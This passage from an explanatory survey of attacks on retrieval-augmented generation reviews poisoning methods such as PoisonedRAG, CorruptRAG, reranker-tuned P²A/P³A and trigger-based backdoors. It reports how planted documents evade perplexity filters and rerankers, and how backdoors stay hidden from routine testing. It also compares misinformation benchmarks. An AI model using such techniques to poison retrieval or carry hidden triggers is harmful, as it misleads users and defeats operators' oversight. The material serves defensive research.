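PoisonedRAG avoids the conflict by giving each document two parts, one for the retriever and one for the generator. The conflict does not arise on every dataset, though. On HotpotQA, the plain false texts had an attack success rate of 100%, slightly above PoisonedRAG's 99%, because the retriever found nearly all of them even without a part written for retrieval.

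In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) took the passage that ranked first for each question and had a language model add a sentence with a false answer, written in the passage's own style. The altered passage stayed in the top ten for only 38.2% of questions. That figure rose to 84.6% after Qian also adjusted the rest of the wording to suit the retriever. A sentence that fits its passage can still lower the passage's rank, because the retriever compresses the whole passage into one vector.

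### From five documents to one

PoisonedRAG worked on large collections. Zou and colleagues tested it on three, with 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, using eight generators from the small Vicuna-7B to GPT-4. The black-box ASR with PaLM 2 was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO, and the ASR was at least 88% for every combination of dataset and generator. On the 21 million passages of the English Wikipedia, it was between 94% and 100%. The false texts were also easy to produce, as GPT-4 needed between one and three attempts, on average, to write each one.

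An attack counted as successful if the response contained the attacker's answer anywhere, so a response that rejected that answer could in principle count too. Zou and colleagues also checked responses by hand, and for the black-box attack the success rate they found was within five percentage points of the automatic one.

The number of planted texts explains much of this success. With five planted texts and k = 5, the generator usually received only planted texts, and the ASR fell as k rose above five and genuine passages entered the prompt. In the bridge example, if the attacker added five versions of B, all scoring 0.84, a system with k = 3 would select A and two versions of B. C would drop out, and most of the retrieved texts would support 1937.

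Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that planting five texts per question takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. When they examined 50 ordinary questions from Natural Questions, most had fewer than three passages supporting the correct answer among the top five, so five planted texts would easily outnumber the genuine ones. Their attack, CorruptRAG, uses a single text per question. The text mentions the correct answer and dismisses it as outdated, to make the generator disregard genuine passages that the attacker has never seen. The attacker must know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system.

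With one text each on Natural Questions, CorruptRAG had an ASR of 85–97% across four GPT models, and black-box PoisonedRAG had 52–69%. The retriever found the planted text for 98% and 99% of questions respectively, so retrieval can't account for the gap. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, dividing ASR by the share selected gives:

- CorruptRAG-AS, the version with fixed wording: 0.97 / 0.98 ≈ 99%
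- PoisonedRAG: 0.69 / 0.99 ≈ 70%

CorruptRAG's attack success rate stayed about the same when Zhang and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 30. One document that discredits the others can outweigh several that only state the right answer, so the weighted vote that described the 2020 generator is a poor model of how these systems handle conflicting passages.

CorruptRAG-AK, the second version, uses a language model to rewrite the fixed wording as connected prose. The rewriting is meant to affect related questions too, such as a yes-or-no version of the original. The attack success rate (ASR) on the original questions was similar, but the rewriting made a large difference when a reranker was used.

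### Documents that read naturally

Automatic filters can catch clumsy planted text by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. Gibberish has higher perplexity than fluent prose. Qian's attack adjusts a single document per question while keeping its perplexity within the range of ordinary passages. Its documents had an average perplexity of 32.4, compared with 28.4 for honest passages and 156.3 for Joint-GCG, the attack with the highest attack success rate in the comparison. A filter with a threshold of 50 caught 94.2% of Joint-GCG's documents and 8.7% of Qian's.

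Ten people with experience in language-technology research then rated 600 documents, 150 of each kind, for how suspicious they looked. They flagged 11 of the honest documents, 22 of Qian's and 85 of PoisonedRAG's. The difference between 11 and 22 isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064), but that is weak evidence that people can't tell the two kinds apart.

Fluency came with a lower attack success rate (ASR), 57.5% against 62.8% for Joint-GCG, on 361,000 passages from Natural Questions with Llama-2-7B as the generator. GPT-4 judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim, which is a stricter test than looking for matching text. Text matching gave an ASR of 68.9%. Even the stricter figure may be too high, because the judged ASR was still 21.3% when Qian planted control documents that were adjusted for the retriever but contained no false answer. Some of the successes may therefore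 come from the scoring or from ordinary errors by the generator.

Qian's method requires the retriever's parameters, which limits the threat. When the target system used a different retriever, the attack success rate averaged 39.3% over five alternatives. The rate also fell as the collection grew, from 59.8% with 100,000 passages to 41.5% with 21 million, though the larger test used a sample of questions. The planted document still reached the top ten for 74.2% of questions in the largest collection, and Qian suggests that the genuine passages retrieved with it diluted its influence. When the false claim contradicted a well-known fact, such as the speed of light, the model's parametric knowledge could override the document.

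*ToxicRAG* reports higher attack success rates (ASR) for attacks that plant a single document written as a story. The document states what people used to believe, describes invented events that overturned that belief, and cites a list of authorities for the new answer. Across four generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the ASR was 86–91% on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS MARCO.

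The collections in that experiment were tiny. The one for Natural Questions held 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones. Planted passages made up more than 40% of the collection, so it hardly tested retrieval. MS MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, comes closer to a real test. The system retrieved a planted document for 66% of its questions, which suggests that the generator adopted the false answer nearly every time it received such a document. A planted document didn't have to rank first to succeed. On Natural Questions, one ranked first for 47% of questions under *ToxicRAG* and for 90% under PoisonedRAG, but PoisonedRAG's ASR was only 30–46%.

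PoisonedRAG's results vary widely between papers. On Natural Questions, its ASR is 97% in the original test with PaLM 2, 52–69% in Zhang and colleagues' test with one planted text, and 30–46% in the *ToxicRAG* comparison. The number of planted texts, the collection, the generator and the scoring differ, so ASRs from different papers are weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

### What a reranker stops

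Most of these tests sent the retriever's top passages straight to the generator. Yang, Liang and colleagues added a reranker between the two in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (ICML 2026). Contriever, a widely used retriever, fetched 100 candidates, and the reranker chose five. They tested 500 questions per dataset, with five planted documents per question.

They used two small rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, and fine-tuned them on 1,000 further questions. The training taught them to score passages that answer a question above other passages retrieved for it. It included no planted documents, so neither reranker had any practice at recognising an attack. On Natural Questions, with Llama3-8B as the generator, the ASRs in percent were:

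| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded instructions | 67.2 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| False text alone | 37.0 | 27.6 | 30.2 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6 | 34.8 | 31.6 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 44.2 | 15.8 | 21.0 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85.8 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85.0 | 27.2 | 27.4 |

Accuracy also recovered under CorruptRAG-AS, rising from 4.2% to 36.6% with MiniLM, almost the 37.4% that the same system reached with no attack. Even without an attack, the reranker added four points. Defences rarely improve normal answers, but a reranker does, and many systems already have one for that reason.

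Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to the reranker processing the question and passage together, so it can detect that a passage with the question pasted into it is incoherent. The system also appended the question to every candidate before reranking, which removed the advantage of planted documents that already contained it. The paper only reports results for the two measures combined, so it's unclear how much a reranker achieves alone. Qian also tested a MiniLM reranker against the fluent single-document attack, and the ASR fell much less, from 57.5% to 46.8%.

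The table suggests that the rerankers penalized tricks for attracting the retriever more than they penalized falsehood. Plain false text, which uses no such tricks, lost only about nine points with MiniLM. Black-box PoisonedRAG and the smoother version of CorruptRAG fell to roughly the same level as the plain text, around 30%, while the formulaic CorruptRAG-AS nearly disappeared. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that rerankers, like retrievers, are poor at telling true statements from false ones on the same topic. Page B in the bridge example is an ordinary sentence with a wrong year, and nothing in these results suggests that a reranker would remove it.

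### Attacks designed for a reranker

Yang and colleagues then designed two attacks to work against rerankers. In the first, P²A, a language model writes a coherent, focused passage in the style of an encyclopedia, and the attacker needs no access to the system. The second, P³A, also changes a few characters, chosen using the reranker's parameters. On Natural Questions with MiniLM as the reranker, P²A had an ASR of 63.0% and P³A 72.2%, compared with 72.6% for black-box PoisonedRAG without a reranker. With ELECTRA, P²A had an ASR of 66.8% and P³A 71.0%.

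When Yang and colleagues limited P³A to one document per question, its attack success rate (ASR) was still 58.6% on Natural Questions, but 31.6% on MS MARCO. The attacker doesn't need to tune documents on the target's own reranker. On HotpotQA, documents tuned on MiniLM had an ASR of 65.8% against ELECTRA, close to the 68.0% for documents tuned on ELECTRA itself. The drop was larger on MS MARCO, from 53.0% to 39.4%, when documents tuned on ELECTRA were used against MiniLM.

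The attacks' success depended partly on the pipeline's settings. P²A's ASR was 76.4% when the reranker chose from 40 candidates and 63.0% when it chose from 100, because the larger pool contained more genuine documents that competed with the planted ones. The number of passages that reached the generator mattered at least as much. P³A's ASR was 61.0% with one passage, peaked at 74.6% with four and fell to 59.8% with ten, while P²A's rose from 40.2% with one passage to 64.0% with eight.

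Yang and colleagues describe P³A's changes as subtle, with about five altered characters per document on average. But their printed example contains stray brackets and broken words such as "Roman rmy", which a spelling check or an attentive reader would probably catch. Defenders should arguably worry more about P²A, even though its attack success rate is lower, because it has no such errors and anyone with access to a language model could produce similar text.

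Qian's attack recovered less when adapted to a reranker, rising from 46.8% to 51.2%, and each document took 42 minutes to prepare instead of 15. Larger rerankers also kept more of the unadapted planted documents out of the top ten. Whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage may depend on how large a reranker the defender can run, but neither paper tested an adapted attack against a large one.

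### False claims and embedded instructions

False claims and embedded instructions can produce the same wrong answer, but they leave different traces.

Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that uses a language model to check texts for signs of an attack. On Natural Questions, it caught 95% of the texts with embedded instructions and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones. Against CorruptRAG, it flagged clean texts more often (20%) than planted ones (10%). A protective instruction to the generator also worked better against embedded instructions, reducing their attack success rate from 78% to 63% but leaving that of CorruptRAG-AS at 94%.

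CorruptRAG is close to the boundary between the two kinds. Its text contains no instructions, but it describes some of the other sources as untrustworthy. Someone revising an encyclopedia article might also legitimately write that older accounts give the wrong year. A filter that removed every such remark would also remove real corrections, including those a system needs when its collection contains outdated pages.

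### Attacks without a fixed list of questions

All the attacks above are targeted, meaning the attacker chooses the questions and answers in advance. A trigger-based attack, also called a backdoor, instead takes effect whenever a certain word or pattern appears in the question. For example, someone could plant a page that the system retrieves for any question containing a particular brand name. The retrieval condition then also requires that the page not be retrieved when the trigger is absent, so an operator who tests the system with ordinary questions may see nothing wrong.

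Tran and colleagues distinguish backdoors by when the attacker installs them. Some attacks, such as Phantom and AgentPoison, add documents without changing the models. Others tamper with training. TrojanRAG compromises the retriever so that it returns the attacker's passages for questions containing a trigger, and BALD fine-tunes the generator to behave unsafely when a retrieved passage contains a trigger. Checking the documents is not a complete defence against the second group, because part of the attack is in the model's parameters.

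Untargeted attacks aim at a wide range of questions. This makes the retrieval condition harder to meet, because one document must be close to many different questions. UniC-RAG, another attack in the survey, groups similar questions and prepares a small set of texts to cover the groups. Tran and colleagues note that its success depends on how well the attacker's sample of questions represents what users ask.

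An attacker can also plant triples in a knowledge graph ("Can a system select a chain of evidence and keep false links out?"), and a search agent may encounter planted pages at several points in one task ("Are models that run their own searches harder to mislead?").

### Pages planted on the open web

In the best-documented case of someone planting a page to influence AI search tools and then writing about it, Thomas Germain of the BBC spent 20 minutes on an article about hot-dog eating. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article cited an invented championship in South Dakota and ranked Germain above made-up rivals and real journalists who had agreed to be named. ChatGPT and Google's tools repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude didn't.

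Germain needed none of the methods described above. The page directly answered an unusual question, which helped it meet both conditions, and it had little competition. A false claim about an obscure person or a small company would often have the same advantages.

Commercial pages benefit from the same weakness. In an interview with Scientific American, Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. Such a post may contain no checkable falsehood. Germain complains that a search engine used to show where a boast came from, while an AI answer can repeat it without that context.

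Some planted pages are set up to commit fraud. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found fake shopping sites in ChatGPT's answers. A shopper who follows such a recommendation can lose money to the fake shop even if every statement about the product is accurate.

Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google has extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search engine. The article also describes a Cornell Tech paper on why such a rule is difficult to enforce at the source.

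## How often do models adopt a false passage, and how is that measured?

Researchers can study the generator separately from retrieval by skipping the search and putting a false passage directly into the prompt. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen systems this way.

### One changed fact

In their test, the model first answers each question without documents, to show whether it gets the answer right on its own. It then answers again with a passage in the prompt. The passage originally supported the correct answer, but one statement has been changed so that it supports a wrong answer of the same type. In passage A about the Ostrel Bridge, for example, 1931 would become 1937 and everything else would stay the same.

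The main measure is the misleading rate (MR). Let K be the set of questions that the model answered correctly without documents. Then:

MR = (1/|K|) × Σ 1[the answer matches the false answer and not the correct one], summed over the questions in K

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right on its own. With the altered passages, it gives the false answer to 16 of those 80, some other wrong answer to 4, and no clear answer to another 4. Its misleading rate is 16/80, or 20%. The 20 questions it couldn't answer alone don't count, because the model might have got them wrong regardless of the passage.

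Seven of the systems were models accessed through an API, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four were smaller open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four were search agents trained with reinforcement learning to run their own searches. Zhou and colleagues disabled live search and gave every system the same fixed passages.

Each system worked under two instructions. The strict one told it to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. The soft one let it prefer its own knowledge where the documents conflicted with well-known facts. Zhou and colleagues also placed the altered statement near the beginning, middle or end of the passage. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the average misleading rates in percent were:

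| Systems | Instruction | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API models | Strict | 20.3 | 20.2 | 25.3 |
| API models | Soft | 8.6 | 8.0 | 12.7 |
| Small open models | Strict | 34.5 | 34.1 | 42.5 |
| Small open models | Soft | 22.9 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Search agents | Strict | 47.7 | 44.2 | 52.2 |
| Search agents | Soft | 36.9 | 35.7 | 40.1 |

Even under the soft instruction, the API models gave up a correct answer on about one question in ten. The rates were similar on medical exam questions in English, where the API models averaged 24.0% under the strict instruction and 11.1% under the soft one.

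The strict figures are hard to interpret as a measure of robustness alone. A model that followed the strict instruction exactly would have a misleading rate close to 100%, unless another passage contradicted the altered one. The API models' rates of 20–25% are therefore partly the result of ignoring the instruction, which happened to be the right thing to do here. The soft condition tests judgement more fairly.

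The search agents' high rates also need careful interpretation, because each system has its own set K and these sets differ a lot in size. On the English medical questions, GPT-5.6 answered 912 of 1,000 correctly without documents, while Search-R1, one of the agents, answered 597. Some of the weaker models' correct answers were probably guesses between the options, and a false passage can change a guessed answer more easily. Zhou and colleagues point out that the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The agents also couldn't look for another source, as they were trained to do. DeepStress and SafeSearch test agents that can search (see "Are models that run their own searches harder to mislead?").

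Two checks support the basic result. Six annotators reviewed 1,000 of the altered passages, and 88.1% met every criterion, including fluency and support for the false answer. In a separate experiment, two of the small models gave the designated false answer at most 0.3% of the time when shown unaltered passages, so the alterations must account for nearly all of the adoption.

### Instructions and the position of the answer

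The strict instruction roughly doubled the API models' misleading rate when the passages were false. The choice of instruction made little difference when the passages were accurate. On TriviaQA, accuracy under the two instructions, averaged over the three positions, differed by half a point or less in each group of systems.

One might expect the strict instruction to have an advantage on questions that the model gets wrong by itself, since there the documents can correct it. Zhou and colleagues looked for this in the separate experiment, which used 500 TriviaQA questions with Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B:

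| Model | Instruction | Right answer lost to a false passage | Wrong answer corrected by an accurate passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Soft | 50.5% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Strict | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Soft | 54.2% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Strict | 63.8% | 73.0% |

The strict instruction did more harm and brought no measurable benefit. That seems a good reason not to tell a model to trust its documents unconditionally, though an operator might do so to stop it from inventing things. But the experiment used trivia questions, most of which have answers that never change. It doesn't cover cases such as a company that revises its prices every month, where a model that prefers its own knowledge could give last year's price.

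The losses in this table are also much larger than the same two models' rates in the main test, where Llama-3-8B averaged about 38% under the strict instruction. The two tests differed in their passages, question selection and scoring, and a misleading rate is meaningful only together with its test setup.

The position of the false statement had a smaller effect than the instruction. Across all fifteen systems, the strict misleading rate on TriviaQA was 37.0% with the statement at the end of the passage, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. The order was the same on the HotpotQA and SearchQA datasets. In a closer check with two models and 300 questions, the misleading rate under the strict instruction was again higher with the statement at the end than in the middle, by about 10 points for both models, but the difference between beginning and middle could have been due to chance.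 So could all the differences under the soft instruction.

This result concerns where a sentence appears within a passage, whereas the studies of prompt order in "How many passages should the system read?" moved whole passages. An attacker could easily use it by putting the false claim last. It's less useful to a defender, who doesn't know which sentence is false.

### Misleading text from the web

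Changing a year in an otherwise accurate passage gives good experimental control, but most misleading text on the web doesn't look like that. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGuard, a test built from ordinary Reddit posts. It has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, and 16,331 posts found by searching Google for those claims. The model has to decide whether each claim is true or false.

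GPT-4 judged each claim with one post as context. The post was labeled supporting if the verdict was right and misleading if it was wrong. About 11% of the posts were misleading, 16% were supporting and the rest were irrelevant. A misleading post may contain nothing false. For example, one post gives accurate figures for 2024, but the claim is about job growth in the 2000s.

The accuracy of the five models, in percent, was:

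| Model | No documents | Top 1 post | Top 5 posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 30.6 |

Every model did worse with retrieved posts than with none, although the prompt warned that the documents might be irrelevant or wrong. The loss was only 1 to 6 points because the retriever often returned nothing misleading. It returned a misleading post for 21.3% of claims when it retrieved one post, and for 44.8% when it retrieved five. Still, three of the five models were slightly more accurate with five posts than with one, so the additional posts seem to have offset some of the damage. According to the abstract of the conference version of *Worse than Zero-shot?*,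 human annotators consistently did better than the models.

The large drop in the last column is partly a product of the labelling. A post is labelled misleading if GPT-4 got the claim wrong after reading it, but GPT-4 may have done so because the claim was difficult. The misleading-only test therefore has a disproportionate share of difficult claims, but its accuracy is compared with accuracy on all claims. The top-1 and top-5 results don't have this problem, since the model judged the same claims with and without posts.

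Medical questions offer firmer ground for labelling, because assessors can compare a page with the medical consensus. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, used 27 questions about general treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy, and 22 about COVID-19. Human assessors had already marked web pages for these questions as helpful or harmful. Amirshahi and colleagues added pages that language models had written to mislead, and gave each of six models one page at a time. These are the shares of answers that agreed with the consensus, in percent, when the question was in neutral wording:

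| Page in the prompt | GPT-4.1, general | GPT-5, general | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Helpful | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Harmful, written by people | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Harmful, rewritten by a model | 60.7 | 55.9 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Helpful, with its facts inverted | 34.5 | 37.1 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
| Written from scratch to mislead | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

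With a harmful human-written page, GPT-4.1's score on the general questions fell from 88.9% to 37.7%. It lost at least 58% of the answers it had right (51.2 out of 88.9), though this figure is approximate because questions with more pages count for more. The API models in RAG-Stress lost far fewer. GPT-4.1 is an older model, and the material in the health study was also more persuasive. A single page was the only evidence and argued for the wrong conclusion throughout, while the passages in RAG-Stress contained one altered statement.

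The models resisted misinformation about COVID-19 much better than misinformation about everyday remedies, such as duct tape for warts. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models with particular care on the pandemic. The training data may instead have contained far more corrections of false claims about COVID-19. Either way, a model's resistance to false passages on a famous topic is a poor predictor of its resistance on an obscure one.

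Adding a helpful page reduced the effect of a misleading one, whichever came first. When the general questions were worded to favour the truth, GPT-4.1 agreed with the consensus in 1.7% of cases after reading a page written from scratch to mislead. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% when the helpful page came first and 45.0% when it came second. The proportion of helpful to misleading text mattered even more in sets of ten text segments. With eight helpful segments and two misleading ones, GPT-4.1 often scored 100%. With eight of the worst misleading segments and two helpful ones, it scored 4.35% on the general questions, even with the favourable wording.

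In another condition, a reranker chose the ten segments from everything available, and more than 90% of its choices were adversarial. GPT-4.1 then scored 13.0% on the neutrally worded general questions. Amirshahi and colleagues take this as evidence that retrieval is the main weakness. That may be right, but adversarial pages made up 77% of the documents before ranking, so a reranker that picked at random would have produced a similar majority.

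The user's wording can mislead a model even without a document. GPT-4.1 scored 88.9% on neutral questions about general treatments, but 66.7% when the user presupposed the wrong answer, for example by mentioning a doctor who had recommended an ineffective treatment. Adding a single helpful page raised the score on these presupposing questions to 93.0%.

### Why another study found models robust

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. They tested eleven models on 1,500 questions, with 5 to 100 passages per question. All the models scored above 80% on three measures of robustness, and GPT-4o and o3-mini exceeded 90%.

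The first reason for the difference is that the models read different kinds of passages. Cao and colleagues retrieved passages from Wikipedia, where false statements are uncommon. They tested how models handle ordinary retrieval errors, such as irrelevant passages, and explicitly excluded attacks that insert false facts.

The second reason is the definition of failure. Their no-degradation rate (NDR) is the share of cases in which the answer with documents is at least as good as the answer without them. Writing f(q, k, o) for the correctness of the answer to question q with k passages in order o, and f(q, 0) for its correctness without documents:

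NDR = average of 1[f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)] over all questions, values of k and orders

A question that the model gets wrong both times counts as a success because nothing got worse, so a model that answered every question wrong would score 100%. This explains why Llama-3.1-8B scored as more robust than the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model knows more, so it has more correct answers that can become wrong.

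The choice of which questions to count can change the result considerably. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly without retrieval, and retrieval turns correct answers into wrong ones on 10% of all questions, its no-degradation rate is 90%. A measure restricted to the questions it originally answered correctly, like the misleading rate, would show that it lost one in six of those answers (10 out of 60).

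The other two measures concern stability. Retrieval size robustness is the share of cases in which the answer is at least as good as it was with any smaller number of passages. Retrieval order robustness is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of correctness across different orders of the same passages, so it equals 1 when order doesn't affect correctness. Neither measure would detect a model that followed a false passage every time.

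Much of the disagreement disappears once the measures are made comparable. In RAGuard, GPT-4o mini lost only 1.4 points of accuracy when given the top five posts. Models seem to handle mediocre search results fairly well, but they do badly when most of the text they are given supports the same wrong answer.

Cao and colleagues also gave the model its own draft answer, written without documents, along with the passages. This made the models more robust but limited how much they could gain from retrieval. Operators face the same trade-off when they decide how much a model should rely on what it already knows.

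### Planted documents under one protocol

A shared protocol makes attack success rates easier to compare. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 attacks and 7 defences under the same conditions. Its benchmark, RAG Security Bench (RSB), uses 100 target questions for each category of attack and discards any question for which the system already gives the attacker's answer. By default, Contriever retrieves the top five passages and GPT-4o-mini generates the answer.

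RSB also varies the amount of correct information in the collection. Besides five standard datasets, it has a medium and a large expansion of each, with extra passages that support the correct answers. On Natural Questions, the attack success rates in percent were:

| Attack | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded instructions, black-box | 94 | 16 | 8 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62 | 11 | 3 |
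| CorruptRAG-AS | 89 | 14 | 0 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88 | 50 | 20 |

PoisonedRAG's 62% is well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues originally reported with PaLM 2, which Google has since retired. Zhang, Xin and colleagues think the change of generator explains most of the gap.

The expansions helped because genuine passages pushed planted ones out of the top five and gave the generator more evidence against those that remained. Retrieval F1, calculated for the planted texts, separates these two effects. It reached 1.00 on HotpotQA, which is possible at k = 5 only if the attacker planted five texts per question. If the attacker planted five throughout, precision equals F1, and an F1 of 0.48 for PoisonedRAG on the medium expansion means that about 48% of the passages the generator read were planted. The attack succeeded for only 11% of questions. For CorruptRAG-AK, the planted share was a little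 lower, at 40%, but the attack succeeded for 50% of questions. Dismissing the correct answer as outdated evidently still works when several genuine passages contradict the planted text.

Additional correct pages therefore help defend against a false one, but not every operator can find them, because an obscure fact, such as the opening year of a minor bridge, might appear on only two pages.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that all ten generators they tested on the original Natural Questions were vulnerable. They single out Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the most resistant, but its advantage was against embedded instructions, which succeeded for 65% of questions, compared with 83–94% for the other nine models. Its resistance to false claims was not unusual. Black-box PoisonedRAG had a success rate of 56% against it and 54% against GPT-4o, while CorruptRAG-AS had a success rate of 85% against both.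 Training a model to ignore commands in documents doesn't appear to help it recognize which documents are true.

The defences also differed widely in effectiveness ("What can be done when some retrieved passages may be false?" explains how they work). A perplexity filter reduced black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions only from 62% to 60%, while RobustRAG reduced it to 31% and TrustRAG to 5%. TrustRAG also raised accuracy from 27% to 68%. The remaining 27% of questions received neither the correct answer nor the attacker's.

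The defence itself may cause part of that remainder. RSB includes an attack called Phantom, which is meant to make the system refuse questions containing a trigger phrase. The retriever never returned Phantom's texts, so the results effectively show performance without an attack. Accuracy on those questions was 99% without a defence and 82% with TrustRAG.

Most of the attacks also worked on more elaborate RAG designs, except those that retrieve only when needed, such as FLARE, which often answered without reading the planted text. Attacks were also less effective in conversations, because the system rewrote each question using the earlier turns and the planted text did not match the new wording.

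### What the scores leave out

Tests with altered facts go back at least to RGB, a benchmark that Jiawei Chen and colleagues released in 2023. It covered both counterfactual passages and irrelevant ones, and accuracy fell as the share of irrelevant passages grew. The newer benchmarks each examine part of the same problem more closely:

| Benchmark | Source of falsehood | Held fixed | Main measure | What it misses |
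|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, RAG-Stress | One altered statement in a passage | Question, and the rest of the passage | Misleading rate | Questions the model can't answer alone; retrieval |
| Zeng and colleagues, RAGuard | Reddit posts | Claims and collection of posts | Accuracy with and without documents | Which answers changed |
| Amirshahi and colleagues, health | Web pages and generated pages | Question, and the pages in the prompt | Agreement with medical consensus | Most topics outside 49 medical questions |
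| Cao and colleagues, eleven models | None added to Wikipedia | Questions and collection | No-degradation rate, stability | False passages |
| Zhang, Xin and colleagues, RSB | Texts from 13 attacks | Target questions, and by default the retriever, generator and k | Attack success rate, accuracy | Honest errors and selective framing |

A model looks more robust on questions it can answer from memory than it would be in practice. People use RAG mainly for things the model doesn't know, where it has no answer of its own to weigh against a false passage. The misleading rate excludes these questions, which made up 241 of the 500 for Qwen3-8B in the separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues. The model could well adopt false passages more often on them, but the misleading rate doesn't measure that.

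Overall accuracy has a different weakness, because the answers that retrieval corrects offset the ones it spoils. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right alone and 70 with documents. Retrieval may have corrected 10 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 25 and spoiled 15. In the second case, the model lost a quarter of its originally correct answers even though its overall accuracy rose. An evaluator can tell the cases apart only by recording the answer to each question both with and without documents.

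The benchmarks also differ in how they treat cautious answers. A system might reply that its sources give both 1931 and 1937 for the Ostrel Bridge, which many readers would consider the best possible answer. RAG-Stress wouldn't count this reply as misled, but its prompt discourages it by instructing the system to give a single answer. In RAGuard, any reply other than one of the permitted verdicts is an error, and in the health study, an undecided answer doesn't match the consensus. In some of the RSB attacks, the attacker's goal is to make the system refuse to answer.

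In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) planted groups of six differently worded passages that all supported the same false answer. Between 47% and 66% of the responses either declined to answer or gave a wrong answer other than the attacker's. The attack success rate counts these responses the same way as correct answers. Two generators had attack success rates within 0.2 points of each other, but one declined 16.5 points more often than the other. For someone asking about a medicine, a system that declines is much safer than one that gives a random wrong answer.

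A drop in how often models give the attacker's answer can also hide new failures. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) compares answers to the same questions with and without a defence. It reports that a defence can stop the attacker's answer on some questions without reducing the overall rate, so that answer must newly appear on others.

The last problem is whether falsehoods made for an experiment resemble real ones. A passage with one altered fact may be too easy to resist, since the rest of the text can reveal the error. Of the 1,000 altered passages that annotators reviewed for Zhou and colleagues, about 3% still revealed the correct answer. In the health study, harmful pages misled GPT-4.1 less often after a language model had rewritten them, perhaps because the rewriting made them sound less natural. But pages that a model wrote from scratch misled GPT-4.1 far more often than anything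 people had written. A benchmark that uses only one kind of false text could therefore make the same model look safe or easily misled, depending on the kind.

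## Can written reasons select evidence better than similarity scores?

A question and the passage that answers it may have little in common. Someone reading a supply contract might ask, "Can we get our lost profits back if they deliver late?" The answer could be in a clause headed "Limitation of liability", which excludes "indirect or consequential loss" and mentions neither profits nor delivery. A lawyer would know to look there. In some recent systems, a language model writes down this knowledge as a rationale to guide the choice of passages.

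The main example is METEORA, which Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Free RAG*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. For the contract question, its language model might write:

1. Look for a clause that limits the supplier's liability.
2. Look for a clause that excludes indirect losses.
3. Look for agreed compensation for late delivery.

The model writes these rationales from the question alone, before it has read any passages. METEORA prompts the model for separate search strategies. For the question "What are the limitations of this approach?", the prompt's sample rationale is to look for sections with titles such as "Threats to Validity". A METEORA rationale therefore describes what good evidence would look like, rather than giving a reason for choosing a particular passage. The selection step still uses cosine similarity, with the rationales in place of the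 question, although the conference's lay summary of *Ranking Free RAG* gives the impression that METEORA judges each retrieved passage and asks for a reason why it is useful.

### Training the model that writes the rationales

Training starts from questions for which people have already marked the correct passage. A language model writes several rationales for each question, and the system checks which passage each one leads to. It then pairs a rationale that leads to the marked passage, labeled as preferred, with one that leads elsewhere, so nobody has to judge the wording. In the contract example, "look for a clause that limits liability" would be preferred to "look for the delivery schedule".

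The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favor one of two texts. Writing q for the question, e for the correct passage, r_w for the preferred rationale and r_l for the dispreferred one, the loss is:

L = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(r_w | q, e) / π_ref(r_w | q, e)) − β log(π_θ(r_l | q, e) / π_ref(r_l | q, e)) ) ]

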